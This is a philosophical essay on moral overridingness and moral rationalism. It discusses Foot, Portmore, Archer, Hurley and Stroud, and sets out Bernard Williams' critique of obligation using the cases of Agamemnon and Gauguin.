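Philippa Foot complained in "Are Moral Considerations Overriding?" (1978) that she knew of no good defence, or even clear statement, of the idea that moral considerations must override all others. Part of the trouble is that "moral consideration" is ambiguous. It can mean a fact that counts morally for or against an act, such as the fact that you promised to do it. Foot calls facts of this kind *evidential*, because they are evidence about whether the act is right. The term can also mean the conclusion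 we draw from all such facts, for example that it would be morally wrong not to do the act. Foot calls such conclusions *verdictive*. Hurley treats her paper as the classic source for how philosophers now discuss the issue.

Foot doubts that either kind of moral consideration always overrides other reasons. Evidential considerations, such as the fact that you promised, are sometimes outweighed even by ordinary moral standards. As she points out, we teach moral rules with exceptions built in, not as rigid rules that people may sometimes ignore. We teach that it is morally permissible to tell a polite lie, to break some promises, and to refuse help when giving it would be too great a burden. So a promise can be outweighed by the burden of keeping it, and you then do nothing wrong by breaking it.

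These exceptions help explain why moral *verdicts* seem impossible to override. In an example from Portmore, a diabetic guest whose blood sugar is dangerously low shouldn't wait for everyone else to be served before she eats. Etiquette may still require her to wait, but she is right to ignore it. If she broke a promise to get to hospital, however, we would say that breaking it was morally fine, so there would be no moral verdict against her to ignore. By the time we conclude that an act is morally wrong, we have usually considered the reasons in its favor.

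Still, a moral verdict can take a cost into account but give it less weight than the agent has reason to give it. Foot therefore doesn't infer that moral verdicts always override other reasons. In a 1972 paper she had argued that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it may be a villain without being irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she later changed her mind about whether moral judgments necessarily supply reasons for action.

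### One promise and one concert

At least three claims are in play:

- *Strong overridingness*: any moral reason, however weak, defeats any non-moral reason, however strong. If the moral reasons favour one act over another, you don't have sufficient reason to do the other.
- *Moral rationalism*: if you are morally required to do something, you have decisive reason to do it.
- *The morally overriding thesis*, as Portmore calls it: if the moral reasons favour one act over another, it is morally wrong to do the other. Non-moral reasons can't make it permissible.

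In Foot's terms, strong overridingness is about evidential considerations, moral rationalism is about verdicts, and the morally overriding thesis is about how we get from the considerations to the verdict. However, Archer points out in *Moral Rationalism Without Overridingness* that Scheffler and Sarah Stroud both use "overridingness" to mean moral rationalism.

Suppose you have promised to help a neighbour hang curtains on Saturday evening. Then a friend offers you a ticket to that night's final concert by a retiring singer you have loved since childhood. You can't reach your neighbour to ask her to release you, and she will be slightly annoyed if you don't turn up. Suppose also that the promise is a moral reason with a weight of 2, and the concert is a non-moral reason with a weight of 8. Portmore has a similar case, in which he misses an appointment to discuss a student's exam grade because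 he would otherwise lose a free trip around the world on a luxury yacht.

Comparing 2 with 8 assumes that moral and non-moral reasons can be weighed on one scale, which some philosophers deny. Portmore describes a chess player in check. Under the rules of chess he must move his king, under etiquette he ought to resign, and he would do best for himself by offering a draw. Morally, he ought to pick up his phone, because he promised to text his wife during the game. Philosophers such as David Copp think there is no further fact about what he ought to do, all things considered. Portmore replies that there often seems to be one. A teacher who has promised to meet a student shouldn't skip the meeting to take a nap. But he should skip it if he has just cracked a tooth, is in agony, and would have to pay thousands of dollars more to have it fixed later. Anyone who says that moral reasons always override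 other reasons, or that other reasons sometimes outweigh them, has to assume that such comparisons make sense.

What the three claims imply about the concert depends on whether it is still wrong to break the promise.

| Claim | If breaking the promise is wrong | If the cost makes breaking it permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Strong overridingness | You have decisive reason to keep it | You still have decisive reason to keep it |
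| Moral rationalism | You have decisive reason to keep it | You may have decisive reason to go to the concert |
| Morally overriding thesis | This is the result it predicts | The thesis is false |

If breaking the promise is wrong, moral rationalists have to say that you have decisive reason to hang the curtains, even though your reason to go to the concert has weight 8 and your reason to keep the promise has weight 2. So they can't accept the case as described. They have to say either that the reason to keep the promise is stronger than it looked or that breaking the promise isn't wrong. Defenders of strong overridingness can accept the case, because on their view the moral reason would override the reason to go to the concert even if that reason had weight 800. Someone who rejects both moral rationalism and strong overridingness can say that it is wrong to go and that you have decisive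 reason to go.

If the cost makes it permissible to break the promise, strong overridingness is very hard to believe. Keeping the promise would then be supererogatory, yet strong overridingness implies that going would be a mistake.

Portmore thinks it is permissible to break the promise in the yacht case. Someone might object that fulfilling a lifelong dream is itself a moral reason, so the moral reasons favour the trip. He replies that it would then be morally bad to keep the appointment, whereas keeping it seems noble, if foolish. This won't persuade a consequentialist who counts your enjoyment as a moral reason and requires you to go if that would do more good.

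Strong overridingness entails moral rationalism if we also assume that moral reasons most favour whatever we are morally required to do, because the reasons behind any requirement would then defeat all other reasons. But moral rationalism doesn't entail strong overridingness. If it is permissible to go to the concert, a moral rationalist can accept that the moral reason, at 2, is outweighed by the non-moral reason, at 8.

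Moral rationalism leads to strong overridingness if we add the morally overriding thesis. If the moral reasons favour hanging the curtains, the morally overriding thesis makes this a requirement, and moral rationalism then gives you decisive reason to do it. So a moral rationalist who thinks you have sufficient reason to go to the concert has to reject the morally overriding thesis, as Portmore does. According to a review of his 2011 book *Commonsense Consequentialism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks we often have sufficient reason to act against the balance of moral reasons, and infers that in those cases morality doesn't require us to follow it.

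### Moral rationalism without overridingness

Even if moral requirements always come with decisive reasons, this may not be because moral reasons are especially powerful. Archer thinks Darwall assumes that it is when he moves from the claim that it is never rational to do what morality forbids to the claim that moral obligations always give us reasons that outweigh any others.

Archer offers a different explanation, the *Constraint Thesis*. Under this thesis, you aren't morally required to do an act if it isn't what you have most reason to do. This is logically equivalent to moral rationalism, just as "all members of the club are over eighteen" is equivalent to "nobody eighteen or under is a member". The members are all over eighteen because the club turns younger people away, and joining doesn't make anybody older. Similarly, moral requirements may always be backed by decisive reasons because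 an act without such backing doesn't count as morally required.

Suppose that your neighbour is moving out on Saturday, and will lose a large deposit if you don't help her. The promise now weighs 12, so you have decisive reason to keep it, and you may well be morally required to. When it weighed only 2, you weren't required to keep it. Moral rationalism is true of both cases, although we never gave the promise any extra weight for being a *moral* reason. (As with Portmore's flowers for his mother, having decisive reason to keep it doesn't guarantee that you are required to.)

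Archer also considers *weak overridingness*, the view that the reasons supporting or provided by moral requirements always override non-moral reasons. On this view, the moral reasons for a supererogatory act, such as giving up your life for a stranger's, can still be outweighed. Weak overridingness closely resembles moral rationalism, but it adds a claim about which reasons explain why you have most reason to do what morality requires. Suppose your promise to help the neighbour weighs 5, a film you want to see weighs 8, and the supper she has offered you weighs 4. You have more reason to help her, by 9 to 8, but the film would have outweighed the promise alone. If you are morally required to help, this case is consistent with moral rationalism but not with weak overridingness, unless being required to help gives you a further reason to help.

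Archer illustrates the difference with marriage. It is a necessary truth that husbands are married, but no particular husband had to get married. Likewise, it may be a necessary truth that moral requirements come with decisive reasons, even if there is no particular act that we would have decisive reason to do whatever happened. On a Saturday with no concert, you are required to hang the curtains and have decisive reason to do so, but it doesn't follow that you would have had decisive reason if there had been a concert. The usual arguments for moral rationalism, such as that it makes no sense to blame people for doing what they had most reason to do, support only the claim about requirements in general.

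If Archer is right, someone can believe both that we should always do what morality requires and that other reasons often outweigh moral ones. This matters for the demandingness objection because, under strong overridingness, Affluent's moral reasons for giving to charity outweigh her reasons to buy her children music lessons, however much she cares about the lessons. Under moral rationalism, her reasons to buy the lessons may be good enough that morality doesn't require her to give the money away.

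### Two senses of a moral verdict

Michael Smith and Darwall think that moral rationalism, or something close to it, is part of what we *mean* by a moral requirement. Foot and Dale Dorsey think that it is a substantive claim and that it is false. Hurley finds it striking that the same claim could seem a conceptual truth to some philosophers and clearly false to others. He suggests that they are using "morally required" in different senses:

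- In the *moral standpoint* sense, you are morally required to do an act if there is decisive reason to do it from the moral point of view.
- In the *rational standpoint* sense, you are morally required to do it only if there is decisive reason to do it, all things considered, and the reasons that make this so are moral ones.

The truth of the sentence "If you are morally required to hang the curtains, you have decisive reason to hang them" depends on the sense of "morally required." Suppose that only the promise counts from the moral point of view. In the moral standpoint sense, you are then required to hang the curtains, because nothing on the other side counts. But all things considered, the concert outweighs the promise by 8 to 2, so you don't have decisive reason to hang them and the sentence is false. In the rational standpoint sense, being required to hang the curtains implies having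 decisive reason to hang them, so the sentence is trivially true. But in this sense you aren't required to hang them, because the concert outweighs the promise.

People who use the moral standpoint sense usually assume that there are moral requirements and ask whether we have decisive reason to comply with them. People who use the rational standpoint sense ask whether there are any moral requirements and, if so, what they are. Hurley borrows a comparison from Smith. The concept of a witch may include having supernatural powers, but this doesn't show that there are any witches.

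Moral rationalism is true by definition in the rational standpoint sense, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. You can't first establish that you are required to hang the curtains and then infer that you have decisive reason to do so, because you can't establish the requirement without considering the concert.

Arguments can also shift from one sense to the other. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer's principle takes account only of sacrifices of comparable *moral* significance, but he concludes that everyone ought to give. Hurley points out that the word "moral" no longer appears in the conclusion. The premises don't establish how much weight to give to sacrifices that matter to us in nonmoral ways.

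The two senses differ less if the moral point of view takes more of our reasons into account. Foot's built-in exceptions are one way of doing this. Hurley reads both Stroud and Seana Shiffrin as holding that considerations such as personal sacrifice matter in themselves from the moral point of view. If the concert weighs 8 from this point of view too, you aren't required to hang the curtains in either sense. But if it weighs only 1, you are required from the moral point of view to hang them, by 2 to 1, even though the concert wins by 8 to 2 all things considered. The plausibility of moral rationalism in the moral standpoint sense therefore depends partly on which moral theory is true, and Stroud uses this against consequentialism.

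### Three claims that cannot all be true

The following claims are inconsistent:

1. We are morally required to do what is best, impartially judged.
2. If we are morally required to do something, we have decisive reason to do it.
3. We sometimes have sufficient reason not to do what is best.

Railton's Juan makes the extra visit to his wife instead of paying for the well. Suppose he has sufficient reason to visit her. If we are required to do what is best, he is required to pay for the well. If moral requirements give decisive reason, he has decisive reason to pay. Our reasons for an act are decisive only if we don't have sufficient reason to do anything else, so Juan can't have sufficient reason to visit his wife, contrary to what we supposed.

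In *Moral overridingness and moral theory*, Stroud (1998) argues that it would be desirable for moral rationalism to be true, and that whether it is true depends crucially on which moral theory we adopt. In a passage that Hurley quotes, she says moral verdicts will fail to override other reasons when the moral calculation leaves out a genuine reason. She argues that consequentialism is apparently incompatible with moral rationalism, and that this counts against consequentialism. This conclusion is modest, since a consequentialist could agree that it would be nice if moral requirements always gave us decisive reason, but regretfully deny that they do.

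Portmore, in *Consequentialism and Moral Rationalism*, credits Stroud with this sort of argument and develops it into a proof that, if moral rationalism is true, utilitarianism is false. He needs only one act that would maximize total well-being but that the agent doesn't have decisive reason to do. He offers several:

- You can save either your partner or a stranger. Their lives would contain equal amounts of well-being, except that the stranger would have one extra second of mild pleasure.
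- You can murder your partner to give a tiny benefit to each of a billion and one well-off people. Your partner would lose a billion units of well-being and each of them would gain one, so the net gain is a single unit. They are rich only because they have exploited people like your partner.
- Anita needs a heart transplant and can get a suitable heart by murdering her estranged uncle without being caught. She would gain slightly more than he would lose.

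Anita's case shows that the argument isn't only about demandingness, because utilitarianism requires her to do something that would *benefit* her. Portmore thinks the problem is that traditional forms of consequentialism ignore reasons that have nothing to do with promoting the good, such as reasons to respect people's autonomy, and reasons that come from our special relations to ourselves and to the people we love. In *Précis*, he writes that he gave up utilitarianism because he couldn't reconcile it with moral rationalism.

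It is hard to deny that you have sufficient reason to save your partner in the first of these cases. If moral rationalism is true, these cases refute the claim that we must always do what is best. But in all three the best outcome is only very slightly better than the alternative, whereas strangers would gain far more from Affluent's money than her children would. The cases therefore don't show that she may buy the music lessons. To defend her in this way, we would have to show that she has sufficient reason to favour her children even when strangers would gain so much more.

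#### What it costs to deny each claim

If we deny that we are required to do what is best, we give up consequentialism as defined here. We can still say that the best act is always *morally* best, but then we need to explain why it is permissible to do something less good. If we say that non-moral reasons can make it permissible, we have to reject the morally overriding thesis and explain how moral and non-moral reasons together determine what is wrong. Portmore's answer is that non-moral reasons can morally justify an act but can't morally require it.

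Consequentialists can keep their theory by denying that moral requirements always give decisive reason. Portmore says that Sidgwick and Singer both accept that utilitarianism requires sacrifices we don't have decisive reason to make, and that neither regards this as an objection to it. But on this view, Juan may have acted wrongly even though he had sufficient reason to visit his wife. If people are blameworthy for knowingly and freely doing wrong, we would have to blame him while admitting that his choice was justified. Sobel rejects moral rationalism, but Portmore quotes him as finding it intuitive that someone who does what he has most reason to do isn't worthy of blame.

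How serious this drawback is depends on whether the intuition about blame independently supports moral rationalism. Mason argues in *Wrongness, Blameworthiness, and Overridingness* that it doesn't, because the best arguments from blame assume moral rationalism at crucial points. Mason takes no position on whether moral rationalism is true, but notes that if it is false, objections like Stroud's and Portmore's will need rethinking. Rejecting moral rationalism also has a practical drawback, because Juan could learn that visiting his wife would be wrong and still have to ask whether he should visit her.

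Consequentialists who want to keep moral rationalism can instead deny that we ever have sufficient reason not to do what is best. Singer's later work with de Lazari-Radek suggests this view. It implies that you would have decisive reason to let your partner die so that a stranger could have an extra second of mild pleasure. Portmore can't think of any plausible theory of reasons on which this is true. Someone who distrusts our intuitions about sacrifice may also distrust the intuition that you have sufficient reason to save your partner. But they would have to conclude that saving your partner is a mistake all things considered, not just morally wrong.

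Hurley's distinction may let us accept all three sentences if "morally required" has a different sense in each of the first two. Perhaps we are required, in the moral standpoint sense, to do what is best, but only requirements in the rational standpoint sense give us decisive reason. Juan would then be required to pay for the well in the first sense but not the second. This removes the contradiction, but critics and consequentialists can still disagree about which kind of requirement people are blameworthy for breaking.

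## Williams against the rule that only an obligation can defeat an obligation

Williams (1985) questions the idea of a moral requirement, which critics and consequentialists who disagree about what Juan is required to do mostly take for granted. In the final chapter of *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he argues that most of us have an inflated notion of obligation, on which only another obligation can justify breaking one. He wants to keep obligations, but as one kind of consideration among many.

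### The morality system

Williams uses "ethics" for everything that bears on how to live, including character, loyalty and kindness. He uses "morality", or "the morality system", for one way of thinking about ethics. He thinks Kant gave the purest account of it, but that it is part of how almost everyone thinks. He titles the chapter "Morality, the Peculiar Institution", and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "the peculiar institution" was the Confederacy's euphemism for slavery.

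In everyday life, an obligation is something you weigh with everything else. You promised to visit a friend, so you have a reason to go. In the morality system, an obligation is a conclusion about what you must do, and it has these features:

- *It is inescapable.* You can have obligations you never agreed to, and it is no excuse that you would rather not live by moral rules at all. Other people can still blame you for breaking them.
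- *Only an obligation can beat an obligation.* If you break one, you are to blame unless you were fulfilling a more stringent one.
- *Obligation out, obligation in.* A particular obligation, such as to help this person now, must come from a more general one.

Suppose you have promised to visit a friend, and then get a unique chance to significantly help a cause you believe in at the same hour. Williams thinks you may reasonably choose the cause. Within the system, though, you escape blame for breaking your promise only if you had a more stringent obligation to help the cause. That obligation would have to come from a general one, and it is hard to say what that could be. You aren't obliged to do everything you can for every cause you adopt. Perhaps you are obliged to help important causes when there is an especially good occasion to do so, but Williams calls this suggestion limp, and it does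 look invented to get the right answer.

In an endnote, Williams qualifies the rule in response to a point from Gilbert Harman. If keeping a minor promise would cost you something vital, such as your health, even a severe moralist may agree that you can break it, but not that you are obliged to. Williams suspects that the moralist will agree only if the interest really is vital. In that case, he suggests, the other person may have an obligation to release you. The rule would then survive in a weaker form, in which the obligation that defeats yours can be someone else's.

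### How general obligations crowd out free choice

Williams thinks these rules can lead people, by natural steps, to a life with no room for doing as they please:

1. You come across someone in danger, and you are obliged to help.
2. A particular obligation must come from a general one, so you have a general obligation to help in emergencies.
3. Many other moral considerations can sometimes justify breaking an obligation, as the cause did. Since only an obligation can do this, they must come from general obligations too.
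4. You therefore have general, open-ended obligations to promote all sorts of moral aims.
5. These still apply when you have nothing particular to do. If you could be doing something better than what you feel like doing, you are obliged to do it.
6. Only an obligation could free you from this one. To do what you like, you would have to owe it to yourself.

Williams calls a duty to oneself a fraudulent item. One reason to agree is that if someone owes you something, you can usually release them from it. If you owed yourself an evening off, you could release yourself whenever you liked, so this duty could hardly outweigh a duty to feed the hungry. A duty to yourself is also a strange explanation of why you are watching a film, since you are watching it because you want to.

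Some philosophers do reason like this. Ross, for example, counted even our own pleasure as a ground of duty. Williams also objects to Ross's "duties of gratitude". A person of good character wants to return a kindness, but it doesn't follow that she is obliged to, especially if she never asked for it. Ross's duty of justice is a duty to upset any distribution of happiness that doesn't match what people deserve. Williams describes this as an incitement to insurrection against the capitalist economy, or any other. Justice is first of all about what ought to happen, and what any one person has to do about it is a further question.

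The argument about free choice is a serious problem for Ross but not for every morality of obligation. Williams says only that such thoughts can take hold, and a believer in obligations can stop at the second step. Someone could accept a general obligation to help in emergencies, along with obligations to keep promises and not to hurt people, and still have most evenings free. The problem arises with open-ended obligations to promote good aims, which Ross accepts.

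### What obligations are for

To replace the inflated notion, Williams distinguishes between how important something is and how much priority people give it when deciding what to do. Some things are important only to a particular person. Henry may care more than anything about completing his stamp collection with a certain stamp, and still see that it isn't important in any wider sense. Other things are simply important, though Williams doubts that anyone can give an undisputed account of what this means.

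A consideration has *deliberative priority* for you if it comes up when you are deciding what to do and outweighs most other considerations. Important things don't always have it. If your daughter is having an operation, where the surgeon cuts matters enormously to you, but it has no deliberative priority for you because the surgeon makes that decision.

Obligations connect importance with priority. People need to be able to rely on others not to kill them, use them or lie to them. One way to ensure this is to raise everyone to give these considerations very high priority, sometimes so high that the alternatives never occur to them. Williams is uneasy about a man who, when discussing how to deal with business rivals, says that of course they could have them killed, but should rule that out from the start, because the idea should never have occurred to him.

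Promises extend this reliability to matters that may not be important in themselves. If you promise to bring the cake, others can count on it, even though cake would not normally be a priority. This also explains why a promise not to kill you would be odd. If someone doesn't already treat not killing you as a priority, you have little reason to trust his promise.

Emergencies create obligations differently. Most decent people have a general concern for others' vital interests, which usually doesn't require them to do anything in particular. When someone collapses in front of you, the emergency turns this concern into an obligation to help. You don't need to derive that obligation from a general one, so the second step of the argument above has no basis.

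Williams uses this to answer moralists who say it is irrational to treat people starving far away differently from people starving nearby. He thinks immediacy is part of what creates this kind of obligation. But he agrees that we should be more concerned about distant suffering than we are, and asks what should count as immediate in the modern world.

Singer's refugees are a harder case for this account than Williams allows. Williams says that people need help only some of the time (unless they are very young, very old or severely disabled), but always need others not to attack them. This is true of most people in rich countries, but the refugees from East Bengal needed food every day. If the purpose of obligations is to secure what people most need to rely on, Williams's account may support a standing obligation to feed them. That obligation would still be limited by its purpose, and wouldn't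 require anyone to give up a free evening for a slightly better use of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds an argument in this account that obligations can't always override other considerations. Obligations matter because of what people need to lead meaningful lives, so obligations can't be the only things that matter, and other things can sometimes outweigh them. The last step doesn't follow, as a fire alarm rule shows. A rule that everyone must leave the building when the alarm sounds exists for safety, and safety isn't all that matters, but it may still be best if everyone obeys the rule every time. To show that an obligation can be outweighed, we need a case in which something matters more than the reliability the obligation provides.

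If the cause is important enough, it can defeat the promise to visit your friend without being an obligation itself. Williams thinks it is simpler to say this than to look for another obligation. He says that obligations in the most serious matters, such as the obligation not to kill, should have virtually absolute priority, but his view allows that other obligations are often defeated.

### When someone must do something

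People sometimes conclude not just that they should do something but that they *must*, and that they can't do anything else. Williams calls this a conclusion of *practical necessity*. He means a "must" that doesn't depend on some further aim the person could drop. The "must" in "I must go now", said by someone who wants to catch the start of a film, is different because that person could skip the film.

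Kant thought that only morality could produce a conclusion of practical necessity, that is, a conclusion that one must do something, because he thought this "must" had to hold whatever a person wanted. Williams argues that such a conclusion can express a desire, as long as the desire is essential to the person. People reach such conclusions for reasons of prudence, self-protection, art or sheer self-assertion. A composer may find that she must finish her symphony in the same sense that someone else finds he must tell the truth.

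A person can also feel that she must do something good that she has no obligation to do. A woman who goes back into a burning house to save a stranger may say that she had no choice, but also that nobody could have demanded it of her or blamed her for staying outside.

This weakens one source of support for the idea that morality always comes first. People often feel that a moral obligation leaves them no choice, and they may take this feeling to show that the obligation has a special authority. If an artist can feel the same way about her work, the feeling doesn't show that. But it doesn't show that art can defeat morality either, since a gambler may be just as convinced that he must win back his money.

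### What a defeated obligation leaves behind

In an earlier paper, "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Williams discusses Agamemnon, the commander of the Greek expedition against Troy in Aeschylus' play. The goddess Artemis is keeping the fleet at Aulis with bad weather, and a prophet reveals that it can sail only if Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigeneia. He is horrified, but he asks how he could desert his fleet, and kills her. The Chorus says that he put on the harness of necessity.

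Defenders of the morality system can't say that he had two conflicting obligations. Their reasoning is as follows:

1. If you are obliged to do something, you can do it.
2. If you are obliged to do X and obliged to do Y, you are obliged to do both X and Y.
3. Agamemnon can't both save the expedition and spare his daughter.
4. So he isn't obliged to do both, and at most one of these was a real obligation.

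The other obligation was only apparent, or *prima facie* in Ross's terms. If Agamemnon acts on the real one, he breaks no obligation and has nothing to reproach himself for. Williams says the system treats any remaining bad feeling as a non-moral regret, like the regret we feel about things that merely happen or that other people do. Ross also accepts that someone who breaks a promise for good reason may owe compensation. Williams finds it hard to see how this fits, since it isn't clear what the compensation is for if no real obligation was broken.

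Williams's solution is to reject the second premise, that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. Agamemnon ought to do each of two things and could do either, but not both. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen agrees with Williams that obligations conflict, but argues that giving up the premise altogether is too crude. If you ought to feed the dog and ought to lock the door, and have time for both, we should be able to infer that you ought to do both. Beirlaen therefore proposes combining obligations only when this is compatible with the principle that "ought" implies "can".

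The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more modern case. After a shipwreck, an officer in an overcrowded lifeboat beats drowning people away with an oar, because the boat will sink if they climb in. Even if this was the only way to avoid a much worse outcome, it would be absurd to tell him afterwards not to give it a second thought. His anguish makes sense because he is the one who did it.

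Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, agrees that a defeated obligation can still bind you or give you reason for regret, but points out that Williams doesn't explain when it does. If you lie to a killer to save his intended victim, you have nothing to regret. If you have to lie to someone who deserves the truth, you should feel guilty even if lying was right. If you miss a meeting with a friend because you stop to help at an accident, your promise still binds you in some way unless your friend has released you from it. In the last two cases someone still has a claim on you, whereas the killer has none. Whether someone has such a claim looks like the right test, although we have to work out who has one before we can tell whether regret is appropriate.

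Fives also accuses Williams of assuming what he needs to prove. Williams distinguishes *thick* ethical concepts, such as cowardice and brutality, which both describe and evaluate, from *thin* ones such as obligation. Fives reads him as holding that thick concepts always settle what to do, as the thought of desertion did for Agamemnon. In a later reply to his critics, Williams did write that obligations are never final practical conclusions, only inputs into decisions. But his attack on the morality system doesn't show that a thin obligation, such as the obligation not to harm others, can never decide what to do.

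This is a good objection to the later claim, but Williams's 1985 argument doesn't depend on that claim. There he says that obligations very often have the highest priority. To refute the rule that only an obligation can defeat an obligation, he needs just one case in which something else defeats one, even if obligations prevail in every other case.

Agamemnon's case isn't a counterexample to the rule, because a commander's responsibilities to his fleet are naturally described as obligations, and a defender can say that one obligation defeated another. It is also easy to think that the wrong obligation won. The play better supports a different claim, that a justified act can still wrong someone.

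### Gauguin and the family he left

The painter Paul Gauguin is a better test, because nobody obliged him to paint. Prospect's *Everyday philosophy* recounts that he left his wife and five children in 1885 to pursue his art. In the essay "Moral Luck", Williams describes a fictional Gauguin who leaves his family without knowing whether he will ever be any good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams asks whether this choice was rational, given Gauguin's interests. He answers that only success could justify it. Since success depends partly on luck, the justification does too.

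Nobody inside the morality system can accept this. Queloz (2022), in *A Shelter from Luck*, explains why by asking what the system is meant to do for people. Some of us are born cleverer, healthier or more lovable than others, which seems unfair. A kind of worth that luck couldn't affect would be a comfort. It would have to matter more than anything else to make up for those inequalities, so moral considerations would always have to override other considerations. It would also have to depend only on what people will, not on their talents or on how things turn out, so that it was equally available to everyone. Williams finds this ideal moving but thinks no value is like this, because even the capacity to try is partly a matter of luck.

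Queloz stresses that Williams doesn't want to throw out the ideas behind the morality system. The mistake about obligation is to extend its force to the whole of life, as if a Roman dictator kept his emergency powers after the emergency was over. Any society also needs something like blame, to bring children up to share its standards and to correct adults who depart from them. Blame tends to work only if people think they deserve it, and otherwise they resent it. So we can't treat it simply as a tool for changing behaviour, even if that is its purpose.

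A plain objection to what Williams says about Gauguin is that, as with Joe and Sally, we get a distorted picture if we look only at what the choice means for the person who makes it. Even if Gauguin succeeds and people admire his paintings for centuries, his wife still has to bring up five children without him. Telling her that the paintings are magnificent does not answer her complaint, because the people who admire them are not the people he left.

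Williams can accept much of this. He says in an endnote that when someone breaks an obligation for a good enough reason, the decision needn't be equally acceptable to everyone, and some people may have more right to complain than others. Queloz (2024) points out in *Moralism as a Dualism in Ethics and Politics* that it is the morality system that excludes justified complaints against a morally justified act. The family's claim also survives by Fives's test, since they never released Gauguin from it.

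If so, his success might justify leaving in one of two ways. It might make leaving morally permissible, although his family can still complain. Art has then defeated an obligation in the everyday sense, as the cause did in the case of the promise, but it hasn't defeated a moral requirement, because leaving wasn't wrong overall. Or leaving might have been wrong, and he still had sufficient reason to do it. Only this second reading conflicts with moral rationalism, and the story doesn't show that it is correct.

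Williams tries to support it by saying that we have "deep and persistent reasons to be grateful" that not everyone is disposed to respect morality. But we can be glad of the results of a decision without thinking it was justified. Many people exist only because a war brought their parents together, and they can be glad to be alive without thinking anyone was right to start the war.

It is also odd to make Gauguin's justification depend on his success. When he left his family, he had only a chance of becoming a great painter. Another man with the same talent and chance who left and then failed would have had just as much reason to go. If a chance of producing great art can justify leaving a family, it justified Gauguin and would have justified the other man too. And if Gauguin could have painted while sending enough money home, even a very good chance of success wouldn't have justified leaving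 his family with nothing.

### Whether the target is our morality

Many philosophers have complained that hardly anyone believes in the morality system. Watanabe collects their objections in *Morality as Misconception of Life* (2024). Darwall thinks Williams confuses obligations all things considered, which are inescapable, with *prima facie* ones, which we can override. Robert Louden points out that even Kant recognised "imperfect" duties that leave people some latitude. Brian Leiter calls it a philosopher's fantasy that ordinary people feel overwhelmed by obligation. Maudemarie Clark suggests that the dispute may be only about how to use the word "moral".

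Watanabe replies that these critics have misidentified what Williams is attacking. Williams writes that morality "encourages" the idea that only an obligation can beat an obligation, and that there is "pressure" within the system to find general obligations. These words suggest that he sees the rules as typical products of the system, not essential to it. In Watanabe's view, the essential part is the belief that we can blame people only for what they did voluntarily, in a very demanding sense that requires that they could have acted otherwise. Many people who have never felt overwhelmed by obligations hold this belief.

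Blaming someone may not show that he had decisive reason to act differently. Watanabe gives the example of a racist whose attitudes are so ingrained that he has no motive, and perhaps no ability, to stop making racist remarks. Blaming him can still be worthwhile, because it may give him a reason to stop that he didn't have before. Williams similarly thinks that blame often involves a fiction, in which we treat people as though moral considerations already gave them reasons.

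Watanabe's reply identifies a widespread belief for Williams to attack, but it doesn't settle whether ordinary morality includes the rule about obligations. The critics say it doesn't, and they seem to be largely right. As Foot noted, we teach children that they may break some promises when keeping them would be too great a burden, and we don't add that they must have a duty to themselves. Most people would let you miss the visit for the sake of the cause without needing to explain how you came to have an obligation to the cause. Williams has a good argument against philosophers like Ross, and perhaps against the rest of us when we feel guilty about a free afternoon, but it is less clear that he has found a mistake in what most people believe about promises.

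### Whether the critique reaches consequentialism

Williams calls utilitarianism a marginal member of the morality system. Utilitarians traditionally want to blame people when blame does some good, whether or not those people acted voluntarily. Yet many utilitarians are extremely conscientious. They give up meat for the sake of the animals and feel guilty when they fall short, without asking whether the guilt is useful.

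When consequentialists weigh outcomes, they don't accept the rule that only an obligation can defeat an obligation. They think your enjoyment of the retiring singer's final concert can outweigh your promise to hang your neighbour's curtains, and they don't need to posit a duty to yourself to explain this.

For consequentialists, the option with the highest total good becomes an obligation, and nothing outside that total can release you from it. So they have the kind of open-ended general obligation that Williams warns about. But they start from this obligation rather than reaching it by the steps he describes, because they think it is always better for more good to come about and see no justification for doing less. Showing that an emergency duty need not derive from a general duty gives them no reason to change their minds.

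Agamemnon's case is harder for consequentialists. If you go to the concert, a consequentialist can regret your neighbour's annoyance as a real loss, and she can advise you to apologise if that would do some good. But she already counted the annoyance in judging your choice the best, so she can't say that you wronged your neighbour by making it. People who think that the ship's officer or Agamemnon has something worse to live with than a bad outcome will find her account incomplete.

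Gauguin's case is easier for the consequentialist. She can say that he acted wrongly if staying would have done more good. If she gives up moral rationalism, she can also leave open whether he had decisive reason to stay.

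## Arguments that moral requirements always win

Moral rationalists hold that if it was wrong of Gauguin to leave his family, he had decisive reason to stay. Some argue for this view from what we ordinarily mean by duty or assume when we blame people, and others from a theory of reason.

### What we mean by "morally required"

The shortest argument is that moral rationalism is true by definition. Michael Smith and Darwall hold that to judge an act morally required is, at least in part, to judge that there is decisive reason to do it. The idea goes back at least to Sidgwick, whom Hurley quotes as saying that "we commonly think that wrong conduct is essentially irrational".

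Archer supports this claim about meaning with evidence from how people talk. Suppose you find a lost child on your way to an important job interview. Once you conclude that you are morally obliged to help her find her parents, you would probably consider the question of what to do settled. Or suppose Alice tells Jack that he is morally obliged to give a tenth of his income to charity. If he gives it and she then accuses him of acting against the balance of reasons, we would think she was confused or insincere.

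Alice's accusation would be just as odd if Jack had only sufficient reason to give. Her case therefore supports the claim that people are always justified in doing their duty, but not the claim that they would be making a mistake if they didn't. The case of the lost child is better evidence that people have decisive reason to do their duty. But Foot could say that we normally consider what we would have to give up to help before we conclude that we are obliged to, so it isn't surprising that this conclusion usually settles whether to help.

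Even if the definition is right, it doesn't follow that anything is morally required. Smith makes this point with his comparison to witches, and Darwall agrees that there might be no genuine moral "oughts" of this kind. In *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, Smith says that moral reasons must be impartial and must apply to people whatever they want. If so, anyone who doubts that such reasons exist should also doubt that anything is morally required.

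Smith tried to remove this doubt in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that there are reasons of this kind only if every possible agent whose desires could survive all reasoned criticism would end up desiring the same things, and he hoped that moral argument would lead them to agree. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he says that this attempt failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and revise their own principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon doesn't. We could say which of them reasoned badly only if we already knew what is worth desiring, but we were supposed to learn that from their agreement.

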